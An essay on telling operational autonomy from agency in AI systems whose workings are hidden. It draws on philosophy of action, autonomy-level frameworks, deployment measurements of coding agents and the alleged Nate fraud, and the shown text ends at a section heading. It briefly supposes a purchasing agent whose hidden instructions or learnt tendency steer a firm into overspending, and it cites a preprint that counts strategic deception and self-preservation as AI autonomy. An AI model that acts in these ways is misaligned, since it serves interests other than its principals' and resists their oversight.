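# Telling autonomy from agency in systems whose workings are hidden

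## What autonomy, agency and hidden workings mean

Engineers, philosophers and regulators ascribe both autonomy and agency to systems that work on their own. A system's autonomy, in the engineer's sense, is the extent to which it runs without human involvement. Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely causing effects as a falling rock does. The two are usually easy to tell apart when a system's workings are visible. A church clock can strike the hours for weeks unattended, but nobody who has seen its gears thinks it has aims. The judgement is harder when users cannot see the workings, and harder still when the makers cannot follow them either. This is the case for many systems that run on large language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive). People who have to supervise such a system, or answer for what it does, often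 want to know whether it merely runs unattended or pursues goals of its own.

### Two senses of autonomy

"Autonomy" began as a political word. In ancient Greece, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, it described self-governing city-states and, with one exception, not individual people. Moral philosophers later applied it to people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), an autonomous person lives by reasons and motives that are their own and not the product of manipulation or other distorting forces. Kant made the idea central to morality, and Mill gave it a basic place in his liberalism. We can call this sense "self-government", which means acting on reasons or values that one has examined and accepts as one's own.

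Engineers usually use "autonomy" in a more modest sense. They call a mobile robot autonomous if it can respond to its surroundings without continuous external control, even though someone else has set its goal and it chooses only the means. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this weak autonomy and reserves "strong autonomy" for a system that could define its own goals and values, on the model of Kant's self-legislation. The weak sense is operational autonomy, which is what "autonomy" on its own means from here on.

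Operational definitions of autonomy differ on whose involvement reduces it. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) adopts a definition under which a system is autonomous if it functions with little or no human intervention after deployment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy by how far the designer intends the system to work without its user, who can be another AI system. A program that defers to a second program at every step, with no person watching either, is highly autonomous by the first definition and hardly autonomous by the second. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a philosopher who says that a system can be technically autonomous while only advising, leaving every decision to a person.

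Self-government is easily confused with running without human intervention. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) first states that autonomy is to self-govern, then continues, "Hence, in AI, autonomy involves the absence of direct, real-time human intervention". This doesn't follow, because a church clock runs without such intervention and governs nothing. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) avoids the confusion by defining an agent as autonomous when no principal (a person or body on whose behalf it acts) retains authority over its behaviour, wherever its goals came from. It treats running unattended as only a feature of behaviour that any form of agency may show. So a system that nobody has checked for a year would not be autonomous so long as its owner kept the authority to redirect it. That authority is a reasonable thing to care about, but it concerns the relation between owner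 and system, and an observer could not infer it from the system's behaviour.

Agency also doesn't guarantee self-government. For example, a cult might manipulate a man into giving away his savings. He plans the transfer, visits the bank and signs the papers without supervision. He exercises agency, but on the philosophers' account he is not autonomous because the cult produced his motive.

### The ordinary idea of agency

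The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. The standard conception in philosophy builds on intentional action, which the standard theory explains by the mental states that cause it. This conception has rivals, since the same entry allows that beings incapable of intentional action may also show genuine agency. Part of the difficulty is that the question "What makes something an action?" changes with what one contrasts an action with, according to the encyclopedia's treatment of action. For example, a deliberate kick differs from a knee-jerk reflex in one way and from a ball rolling downhill in another.

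Accounts of agency differ on how much a system needs before it counts as an agent. The everyday idea is enough to start with. An agent does things for the sake of some goal, and the goal is its own at least in the sense that it guides what the agent does. The agent need not have invented the goal, since an employee who takes on an employer's aim and works towards it is still acting.

Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, each on a continuous scale, rather than setting a single threshold. A system may represent its surroundings and its options, have goals, attach expected values to possible actions, select among them, plan and monitor itself over time, and learn when results differ from expectations. The seventh capacity is autonomy, the exercise of the other six without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch is at the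 bottom, with one fixed response to one stimulus. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room and checks the dust level scores low, though Chai and Railton see little reason to deny it some claim to agency. They compare it to a sponge larva, which can swim towards light and find a place on the reef to anchor.

A system can have operational autonomy without agency, even if autonomy is an ingredient of agency. The autonomy that Chai and Railton list as their seventh capacity is narrower than operational autonomy. It consists in exercising the other six capacities, so a system that lacks those can't have it. Operational autonomy requires none of the six, since even the light switch can run without people for a decade.

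### Varying one without the other

Buying supplies for a shop can illustrate each combination of autonomy and agency. The workings are open in every case, because the paperwork and the computer script are available to read and the two human buyers can explain their aims.

| | Low operational autonomy | High operational autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **No agency** | A paper order form that a clerk fills in for each purchase | A script that sends the same order every Monday |
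| **Agency** | A trainee buyer whose manager approves each purchase | An experienced buyer whom the manager leaves alone for the season |

Along either row, the only relevant difference is supervision. The trainee compares prices, guesses at demand and tries to get the shop a good deal whether or not the manager signs the form. Down either column, human involvement stays about the same, but a goal-seeker replaces a mechanism. The script is more autonomous than the trainee by any measure, but it has no goal, so it will keep ordering umbrellas through a drought.

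*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* separates the two in the same way for software. A system's autonomy depends partly on whether it seeks approval, and its agency depends partly on whether it changes its environment through tools, so one AI agent can have more agency and less autonomy than another. The paper's definition of agency takes "intention" broadly as an impetus for action, and many philosophers would require more. The table doesn't depend on that choice, because nobody doubts that the two buyers are agents.

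In practice, autonomy and agency tend to increase together, since people give long unsupervised jobs to people or systems that can plan. Research designs can also combine them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), which reports experiments on how people assign causes when AI is involved, uses "agent" and "autonomy" "almost interchangeably". The stated reason is that autonomy was the only component of agency that the experimenters varied. They defined autonomy to include both freedom from outside control and the self-generation of goals, which the table separates. This is a legitimate experimental design, but it can't show which of the two influenced the participants.

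### A timer, a thermostat and a purchasing agent

Three systems will serve as test cases. The simplest is a heating timer, which switches a boiler on at six and off at nine, whatever the weather. The householder sets it in October and may not touch it again until spring.

A thermostat adds feedback. It measures the temperature of the room, compares the reading with a setting, and turns on the boiler when the reading is too low. If someone opens a window, the boiler runs for longer, while the timer's behaviour would not change. People disagree about whether this gives the thermostat some agency. Chai and Railton grant the minimal dimension of agency to any device that starts a fixed response to a stimulus. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires more in a 2026 working paper. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account of that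 paper, agency there involves independent goal formulation, long-term reasoning and strategic adaptation, and a thermostat is an example of something that operates independently without being able to reason about goals. Both sides could agree on how a thermostat works and still differ over what "agency" means.

The remaining case is a purchasing agent built on a language model. Suppose a small firm tells it to keep the office kitchen stocked for under £200 a month. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article for the French data protection authority, describes how such systems work. The model breaks the request into steps, produces formatted calls to outside software such as search engines and shops, takes in the results, and continues until the task is done. Some steps may wait for the user's approval. Darous lists among the current applications online shopping assistants that help users from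 choosing a product to confirming the purchase.

The vendor in this example discloses neither the model's weights nor its instructions. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The instructions are text that the vendor places before every customer's request. In March the system switches the firm to a more expensive brand of coffee. The office manager can see the order, and can ask for a reason and get a fluent answer. The vendor's instructions may favour a partner company, training may have left the model with a persistent tendency to steer towards higher spending, or the shop's website may just have listed that brand first. The manager cannot distinguish between these causes using only the order and the system's answer.

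### Mediation and the black box

Mediation is the general name for the computation, the other devices and the people through which an input becomes an outcome, as when the manager's instruction leads to coffee on the shelf. The French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour gave the best-known account of it, first in lectures that became *On Technical Mediation* and then in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his 1999 book *Pandora's Hope*. He distinguishes four meanings of the term.

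The chapter starts from two slogans about firearms. "Guns kill people" attributes the killing to the gun, while "people kill people" treats the gun as a neutral tool. Latour rejects both because a person and a gun together may pursue a goal that neither would have pursued alone. Someone who wanted only to injure may, with a gun in hand, want to kill. Latour calls this interference, or the translation of goals. He then turns to composition, using the example of a chimpanzee that sharpens a stick to reach a banana. The chimpanzee has put together a chain of sub-tasks, and it shares the credit for reaching the banana with the stick. Latour applies the same reasoning to aircraft, writing that "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies."

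Delegation is easiest to see in a speed bump. Campus engineers want drivers to slow down to keep students safe. Drivers who ignore the sign still slow down for the bump, to protect their suspension. The bump keeps slowing traffic as the engineers intended, long after they have left.

The remaining meaning, third in Latour's order, is blackboxing, which Latour says makes "the joint production of actors and artifacts entirely opaque". An overhead projector in a lecture hall counts as one thing, or as nothing, because the audience doesn't notice it. When it breaks down, repairers gather round it, and it turns out to consist of a lens, a bulb and other parts, each with makers and a history. Latour sets out seven steps by which unconnected components become a single unit that everybody takes for granted, and a breakdown can reverse them.

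All four apply to the purchasing agent. Like the campus engineers, the vendor's engineer is absent while a text from last year still shapes today's order. "The agent bought coffee" is shorthand for a composition that includes the model, the shop's search ranking, a payment company and a warehouse worker. The manager's wish for cheap supplies may combine with the vendor's wish to please a partner and produce a purchase that neither specified.

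Latour's account does not separate agents from everything else. Latour uses "actant" for anything, human or not, that contributes to an action, and says that purposeful action belongs to institutions rather than to objects or individual humans. *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology* explains that, on this view, artifacts become agents by existing in a form that makes a difference to others, and that the features that make them agents do not amount to autonomy in the sense of moral theory. By that standard, the speed bump is an agent, as is the experienced buyer. Latour deliberately sets aside the contrast between acting and merely causing effects, so anyone who wants to draw it needs a different account. Latour's account is still useful as a warning that a result can surprise everybody simply because so many steps lie between the instruction and the outcome, even if nothing along the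 way has a goal.

### Opacity is always opacity to someone

Latour's projector is opaque mostly because nobody bothers to look, and a screwdriver cures that. Some processes resist the screwdriver. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, where a machine performs so many steps so fast that no person or group of people can in practice reproduce them. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, offered a pair of definitions:

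- A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t exactly when X lacks, at t, complete knowledge of those parts of it that are epistemically relevant.
- The opacity is essential exactly when X, being the kind of creature X is, could never have that complete knowledge.

Under both definitions, a system is opaque to a particular person, and under the weaker one, at a particular time. Calling a system opaque is therefore incomplete without saying to whom and, under the weaker definition, when. The heating timer is opaque to a tenant who has never opened the case but clear to its designer. Opacity can also disappear over time. Two critics, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, suggested that new mathematics might one day exactly solve the equations that simulations now only approximate, and Humphreys agreed that this would remove the opacity.

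Which elements of a process are "relevant" depends on the kind of process, according to Humphreys, who gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs and another finds too trivial to count. Read strictly, the definition makes a process opaque to anyone who does not know every relevant element, and Humphreys leaves readers to define partial and full opacity for themselves. For someone judging agency, the relevant elements are those that would show whether the system pursues a goal, and these may be few. For example, an engineer can know that a thermostat compares temperatures and operates a switch without knowing its metallurgy.

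A system's workings can also stay hidden from someone who has every detail of them, which is more troubling. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of computer tape, and its owner would have no way of recognising turbulence or temperature in it. A firm that obtained the purchasing agent's weights might be no better off, because it would have every number but no obvious place to look for a goal.

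People fail to understand a process for different reasons. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks*, a 2016 article about spam filters, credit scoring and other systems that classify and rank, distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and states keep some workings secret on purpose. Others are open to inspection, but the people affected lack the technical training to understand them. The third source is the character of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they have to run. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* fairly criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity itself, and identifies the third source as a variant of Humphreys's notion. It adds that policy should take the source of opacity into account. Disclosure removes secrecy, and an expert can make up for a user's lack of training, but neither does much about scale.

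The purchasing agent is opaque to different people for different reasons. The office manager faces all three sources of opacity, which are secrecy, lack of training and the model's scale. A machine-learning engineer at another company has the training but still faces the secrecy and the scale. The vendor's own engineers can read the standing instructions, and if they built the model they can also inspect its weights, so only the scale is an obstacle. If the vendor rents the model from a larger laboratory, its engineers face that laboratory's secrecy too. A user may therefore call such a system unknowable only because the vendor has declined to publish how it works.

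### Loose talk of agents

Everyday vocabulary adds to the confusion. The industry uses "AI agent" and "agentic AI" interchangeably, according to PPC Land's report on *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), an OECD paper that compares existing definitions of the two terms. All 18 sources the paper reviewed mentioned objectives and outputs, but only four mentioned data and input. The OECD's own summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, uses "AI agent" for a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy in pursuit of specific goals. It says "agentic AI" generally means several such agents coordinating over longer periods with little supervision.

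Regulators don't agree on one usage either. Darous reports that Spain's data protection authority requires an AI agent to use language models, which excludes the classic robot vacuum cleaner. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, describes an agent in computing as software or a system that carries out tasks with varying sophistication and automation, and gives automatic stock ordering as an example. The Monday script, which the table lists under "no agency", might well be an agent by that definition. Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and found that legal definitions confuse what a model can do with the architecture around it, and describe statistical text prediction as deliberation. The label "agent" on a product is therefore very weak evidence of agency in the philosopher's sense. Cheong and colleagues likewise treat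 "agentic AI" as a technical term that needs separating from the philosophical concept.

### What "the distinction blurs" may mean

People who say that the line between autonomy and agency blurs in systems like the purchasing agent may be making a claim about knowledge, about fact or about practice.

The claim about knowledge is that the system either has goals of its own or merely runs unattended, and we cannot find out which. There is a right answer about the coffee, but the firm lacks the access to find it. If a learnt tendency towards higher spending lies behind the order, it would presumably show up again with tea or a different shop, whereas the effect of a line about one partner's coffee would not. Since opacity is relative to a person and a time, so is this claim, and anyone who makes it has to say who "we" are. It may be true for the office manager but false for the vendor, or true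 for everybody this year but false in five years.

The claim about fact is that there is nothing further to find out. A thermostat can be described as a switch, based on its wiring, or as something that keeps the room at 20 degrees, based on its effect. Both descriptions are accurate, and no further fact makes one of them the real one. On this view, publishing the purchasing agent's weights and instructions would give people new and perhaps better ways to describe it, but would not reveal whether it had been an agent all along. Latour makes a similar claim about the projector, which counts as one thing, many or none depending on the stage at which one looks.

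The claim about practice is that the answer, if there is one, makes no difference to what anybody should do. A firm that has overspent will put a limit on the company card whether the cause was a goal or a quirk of the shop's website. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a preprint on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend), makes a version of this claim. It argues that the difference between "philosophical" and "operational" autonomy "doesn't matter" for alignment because it doesn't change the behaviour that people have to manage. But the preprint uses "operational autonomy" to mean independent goal-setting, strategic deception and self-preservation without subjective experience, which is far more than running unattended. It dismisses the question of inner experience, and somebody could agree with that and still think it matters a great deal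 whether a system has goals.

The claims about knowledge and fact are inconsistent when made about the same property, because nobody can be ignorant of a fact that doesn't exist. The claim about practice is compatible with either. Different evidence would also count against each claim. A reliable test for goals in a closed system would refute the claim about knowledge. A defender of the claim about fact could accept every result and say that the test had picked out a useful description. The claim about practice would be undermined only if the systems that passed needed different handling from those that failed.

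## Judging autonomy from the record of human involvement

Operational autonomy depends only on how much people help a system, so a full record of what they did is enough to determine how autonomous it was, even if nobody understands its computation. The office manager cannot find out why the purchasing agent switched to a more expensive coffee, but can find out how often somebody had to help it buy coffee. Similarly, someone who watches a church clock for a month and sees no one touch it knows how autonomously it ran, even if they don't know how the clock works.

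If a system's autonomy can be judged from the record of human involvement, its hidden workings are an obstacle only to judging its agency. A regulator who cares only about staffing could then reasonably choose not to look inside. The claim is mostly right, but it depends on whose involvement we count and in what units, and it fails badly when the record leaves people out.

### Five roles for the user

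Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank an agent by the role that it leaves to its user. They imagine one request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy, and describe how the same agent would handle it at five levels:

1. The user is an operator, who plans and does the work. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when asked.
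2. The user is a collaborator. Both sides plan, they divide the tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
3. The user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out the work but keeps asking for preferences and expert advice. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take the controls.
4. The user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password, or has reached an action that requires a signature.
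5. The user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The model, its tools and its computer are the same at all five levels, so understanding every weight in the model would not reveal the level. That depends on how the developer has set up the interaction between agent and user. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about program code, which takes little effort to inspect. They say inspection may do as a preliminary check but misses how the agent and the user actually interact. This strongly supports the claim, since examining the computation does not show how autonomous the agent is.

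They also give two cases that distinguish autonomy from agency. One agent can use only a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background and does large numbers of sums unsupervised. The other has many tools and deliberately asks its user for feedback to improve its next actions. The calculator agent has more autonomy and less agency. The ranking by autonomy is based on the requests for feedback, so it would hold even if a philosopher denied that either agent had agency.

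Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user. If it falls short of a chosen pass mark, a user starts to help, at first only by approving and rejecting, then by giving advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. But an agent can fail the first round either because its developer built it to stop and wait for an approval that never comes, or because it is free to carry on but isn't good enough at the tasks. The test gives both agents a low level, although only the first was designed for close supervision.

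### Able to manage alone, or allowed to

The test conflates two properties that roboticists distinguish. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, call them self-sufficiency, an entity's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had a good deal of self-sufficiency but little self-directedness. They could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, but a failure would have been so expensive that a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is leaving a machine alone in a situation it can't handle.

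A record of human involvement mainly shows how self-directed a machine is. The rovers' record would be full of commands from Earth, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the rovers needed all of them. Judging self-sufficiency requires knowing how the machine does when people don't intervene, and how the work turned out. This takes trials or outcome data, which a list of interventions doesn't contain, but it still doesn't require seeing the computation.

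Bradshaw and colleagues think that levels of autonomy are a poor scientific foundation. A machine can be low on one dimension and high on the other, so there may be no fact about which of two machines is higher overall. They also cite a US Defense Science Board task force that advised the Pentagon to abandon its debate over how to define levels. A mission consists of many functions that change as it goes on, and people may handle some while the machine handles others. If the kitchen agent chooses the brand alone, asks before paying, and leaves the unpacking to a person, no single level describes the whole task.

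How autonomous a system is also depends on its task and setting. Bradshaw and colleagues say a thermostat has an "admirable degree" of both self-sufficiency and self-directedness at its one small job, but point out that a home model would not cope outdoors in Antarctica. HIIG's *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), an essay from a Berlin institute for internet research, takes up their distinction and treats autonomy as a relation between people and machines instead of a property of the machine. A description such as "95% autonomous" is therefore incomplete without the task, the setting and the people involved.

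### Nobody in charge

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* proposes a different test, under which an agent is autonomous only if no principal retains authority over it. A car that drives itself across town fails this test if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. The paper grants that the car may be operationally self-sufficient but classifies it as delegated. A thermostat's setting counts as a minimal mandate because the householder gives the device a task and can change or withdraw it. The thermostat is therefore a "delegated system", but it is too simple to be an agent of any kind.

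The paper also distinguishes this authority from ownership. An agent whose owner can shut it down could still be autonomous, because nobody holds a revocable authorisation over how it pursues its goals.

The three approaches can therefore lead to very different judgments of the same system. When the passenger sleeps through a trip, the driverless car ranks near the top for autonomy by the log of human involvement. It is also highly self-sufficient on familiar roads, but it has no autonomy in the sense of retained authority. The reverse could happen if a software company released an agent with a fixed goal and then dissolved itself, leaving no one entitled to redirect the agent. If the agent asked people online for advice before every step, it would be among the least autonomous systems by the log, although it would be autonomous by the authority test.

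An observer-level agent, whose user has no control except an off-switch, is a harder case. Feng and colleagues call it fully autonomous, but under the authority test that depends on whether the user can withdraw its permission to act or only cut its power. A log of involvement wouldn't settle this, though a contract might. So the authority test doesn't require seeing the computation either, but the evidence for it is legal and organisational.

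The log is the right measure of how far a system runs without people. The authority test is better suited to determining who may redirect the system. A firm that confuses the two could think it has controlled a system closely because it has kept the right to do so.

### A log of 1,000 purchases

Suppose the kitchen agent buys one item at a time, four per eight-hour working day. A log of 1,000 purchases then covers 250 days, or 2,000 working hours. The firm has told the agent to ask before spending more than £3. It asks 400 times, and the manager always says yes. In another 50 cases, a person has to step in because a login has expired or the shop has rejected the card. If approvals count as interventions, people intervene in 450 of the purchases.

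The share completed without a person is 550 out of 1,000, or 55%. The mean time between interventions is 2,000 hours divided by 450, or about 4.4 hours.

Now the manager switches off the approval rule and changes nothing else. To isolate the effect of this change, we assume the agent makes the same purchases and runs into the same 50 problems.

| | Approval above £3 | No approval rule |
|---|---|---|
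| Purchases with a person involved | 450 | 50 |
| Share completed without a person | 55% | 95% |
| Mean working time between interventions | 4.4 hours | 40 hours |
| Role of the user | Approver (level 4) | Approver (level 4) |
| Does the firm retain authority? | Yes | Yes |

One click has multiplied the time between interventions by nine. The agent's weights, instructions and purchases are the same as before, so whether it has a goal of its own has not changed. The rise from 55% to 95% comes from a change in the customer's settings, so a vendor would be wrong to advertise it as a sign that the product has become more of an agent.

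The two bottom rows do not change. The user is still an approver in the second column, because the agent still turns to a person when it is stuck, and the firm can still redirect it. The five levels are so broad that the amount people do can change a lot without changing the level.

The percentages also depend on whether the vendor counts purchases or steps. If each purchase takes ten steps, such as searching, comparing and paying, and each intervention touches only one step, then people were involved in 450 of 10,000 steps. Counted this way, the same log gives 95.5% under the approval rule instead of 55%. Both figures are correct, so a buyer comparing two products has to check that both vendors counted the same thing.

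Time between interventions has a different weakness, since it depends on the agent's speed. An agent that made the same 1,000 purchases in half the time, with the same 50 problems, would go only 20 hours between interventions and look half as autonomous. Averages also hide clusters. Suppose 40 of the 50 problems came in a single fortnight, when the shop redesigned its login page and every purchase needed help. For the rest of the year the agent averaged 192 working hours between interventions, so the 40-hour average describes neither period. A useful report would give the longest and shortest runs and what ended them.

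The vendor's staff wrote the agent's instructions before the first purchase and may have revised them in March, but the log shows neither act against any order. Leaving out the original design seems reasonable, since otherwise no artefact would have any autonomy. But a revision in the middle of the year is a human intervention in a running system, and the log should show it.

### How long deployed agents run

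Companies have begun to publish figures from real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and requests that reach its models from other firms' software. For Claude Code, the researchers timed each turn, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. These figures are best read as a baseline, because they stop in early 2026 and come mostly from software work.

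A short turn is weak evidence of close supervision, since most short turns may be small jobs that the agent finished. The rise in the longest turns was smooth across releases of new models, whereas better computation alone would have produced jumps. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product all contributed. Real users also show a change like the one from 55% to 95% in the invented log. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

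Those experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newer users. So autonomy rose by one measure and fell by another. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking each action in advance and instead watch and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. Tracking interventions together with success rates comes closer to measuring self-sufficiency than counting approvals does.

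Outside its own product, Anthropic could see only individual tool calls, which are requests by a model to use other software. About 73% of them appeared to have a human in the loop. A Claude model judged this from the surrounding text, and manual checks showed that it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, for example when a person's message was only material for the agent to analyse. Anthropic therefore expects the true figure to be lower, but warns that customers may also review an agent's work later, out of its sight, which would raise the figure. Although Anthropic had full access to its own model, it could not tell how autonomous its customers' systems were because it could not see the people around them.

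### When the record leaves people out

A record may show no human involvement because someone has hidden the person involved. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen, an official and inventor, showed the Habsburg court in Vienna a life-sized figure in Ottoman dress that sat behind a cabinet and played strong chess. Before a game he opened the cabinet's doors in turn and held a candle behind the clockwork. A human player inside moved out of view on a sliding seat as each door opened. A spectator keeping a log would have recorded a man winding the machine but nobody choosing its moves. Looking inside the cabinet made spectators more likely to believe that the machine played by itself, because the clockwork had been put there for them to see.

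The Turk, as people called it, toured for decades. Edgar Allan Poe watched it in America and argued in an 1836 essay that a man was inside. Part of his evidence was that an assistant named Schlumberger travelled with the show but was never in sight during a game, and that the performances stopped when Schlumberger fell ill.

A shopping app called Nate allegedly worked in much the same way. It offered to complete purchases on any retail website with a single tap, and its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that it did so with AI. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), a civil fraud suit by the US securities regulator, when one investor asked how often a human needed to get involved, Saniger answered in February 2020 that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. The regulator alleges that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing virtually all the orders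 by hand, and that in June 2021 an employee told Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That autumn, Nate added simple bots, which began to handle a significant portion of the orders.

Saniger also faces criminal charges. He has pleaded not guilty, and the account of Nate's staffing is still an allegation. *The First Real Test*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes the case as the first over claims about AI to head for trial instead of a settlement.

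The earlier log with no approval rule shows 950 purchases completed without a person. If the vendor's remote staff secretly completed 300 of those, the firm's manager would not notice, because the coffee would still arrive. But the true number completed without a person would be 650, so the share would fall from 95% to 65%. People would have been involved in 350 purchases instead of 50, and the mean time between interventions would fall from 40 hours to about 5.7.

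With the approval rule on, correcting the figure requires records that identify each order, because totals don't show which purchases the 300 hidden cases belong to. The true share is 25% if all 300 were among the 550 purchases that seemed to need nobody, but it is still 55% if they were all among the 450 in which the manager or a colleague was already involved.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy by the involvement of the user, meaning whoever made the request. The vendor's hidden clerks made no request, so their work doesn't affect the system's autonomy under this definition. That is sensible for someone designing a product, who wants to know how much the customer has to do, but a judgment of operational autonomy, or whether the machine runs without people, has to count everyone involved, including the clerks.

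Deliberate secrecy about staff prevents the judgement in these cases, and access to the computation would hardly have helped. Nate owned real AI technology and employed data scientists to develop it, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), so an investor's engineer could have examined a genuine model and been reassured. Demonstrations were no better as evidence. The SEC alleges that engineers stood by during them to make sure test purchases went through, and that staff had a list of investors' email addresses so they could complete those orders promptly.

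A dashboard of Nate's automation rate would have exposed the error most directly, but Saniger allegedly restricted access to it, calling the data a trade secret. An auditor without such a dashboard could ask for payroll records and contractors' invoices, which would show that people were doing the work but not on which orders. Matching staff login records to order numbers would identify the orders. Bills or usage logs from the company that hosts the model are a useful cross-check, because a purchase made entirely by a clerk may not have used a model.

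Even outsiders can detect hidden staff from slow or interrupted service. Saniger allegedly told an investor that an order took 10 seconds on average, and a person typing in an address and card number takes much longer. PhilSTAR Life, a Philippine news site, quotes the indictment's account of a natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 that caused a backlog of Nate purchases, after which the company set up a second call centre in Romania. A storm in the Philippines would not obviously slow down software on an American server, just as Schlumberger's illness would not stop clockwork. Neither sign is conclusive, since a model can be slow and a vendor can delay some orders so that clerks and software appear equally fast.

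Records can also overstate human involvement. If the manager grows tired of approving and installs a script that clicks "yes", the log will show 400 human approvals that no human gave.

An audit can be small. Suppose an auditor picks ten of the 950 supposedly unattended purchases at random and traces each one through login and usage records. If staff completed 300 of the 950, the chance that all ten were completed without staff is about 2%. The auditor has to choose the purchases after the vendor has completed them, because a vendor that knows which purchases will be traced can leave those to the software.

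## Deciding what would count as agency

A log of human involvement can show that the purchasing agent bought coffee for a year with almost no help, without showing whether it was pursuing a goal. To determine that, an observer first has to decide what counts as pursuing a goal. Philosophers have given several answers, and they disagree even about whether a thermostat pursues goals.

Each of the five main accounts of agency requires the observer to examine something different: the software's internal states, its behaviour, what keeps it in existence, its designers' purposes, or the chain of people and things around it. Hidden workings are therefore a serious obstacle under some accounts but hardly matter under others.

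### Beliefs and desires that cause the action

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that people's reasons for acting are also causes of their actions. On this account, an agent acts when its beliefs and desires both make the action reasonable and cause it. Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives the example of someone who takes coffee from the cupboard because they want a cup of coffee and believe there is some inside. The same arm movement would not have been an action if a muscle spasm had caused it.

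Davidson held that to have beliefs, an agent needs the concepts of truth and falsity, and that these come only with language, as Tomczyk explains in *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2024). Only humans would then qualify. This looks too strict, since most people would say that a dog digging up a bone is doing something for a reason. A defender can drop the language requirement and require only some inner representation of how things are and of how the agent wants them to be.

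The word "cause" creates a harder problem. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and believes that letting go would do it, and this thought unnerves the climber so much that his grip loosens. The belief and desire caused the result they would justify, but the climber did not drop the man on purpose. The usual reply is that beliefs and desires must guide an action in the right way, not merely trigger it. Davidson doubted that anyone could specify the right way, but the reply is still useful to an investigator. If an engineer found a state inside the purchasing agent that represents high spending as good, the engineer would still have to show that this state steered the comparison of brands in March, since it might only have disrupted the arithmetic.

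The heating timer is not an agent on this account, because it represents only the time. The thermostat's sensor tracks the temperature, and its setting works a little like a desire, but Davidson would exclude the thermostat because it has no concept of truth. Someone who drops the language requirement will find it harder to explain why the thermostat is not an agent.

Whether the purchasing agent has agency depends on what happens inside it. It could produce the sentence "I chose this brand for its quality" even if no belief about quality caused the order. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) reviews the debate over whether language models have beliefs. Critics call them "stochastic parrots", which only fit outputs to inputs statistically. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann answer that a model may predict text better if it forms an accurate picture of the world. Gurnee and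 Tegmark found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode coordinates in space and time. These neurons are good evidence of something like a map, but not of desires, and Davidson's account requires both beliefs and desires.

This evidence is easy to get from some software. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, turn Davidson's account into criteria for AI and apply them to a simple simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. Its beliefs are explicit probabilities and its desires are explicit preferences over what it will observe, so anyone with access to the program can see why it turned left. A large language model has no labelled store of beliefs and desires.

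Operational autonomy doesn't affect the result, because a trainee buyer's beliefs and desires cause the proposed purchase whether or not a manager has to approve it.

### What the intentional stance picks out

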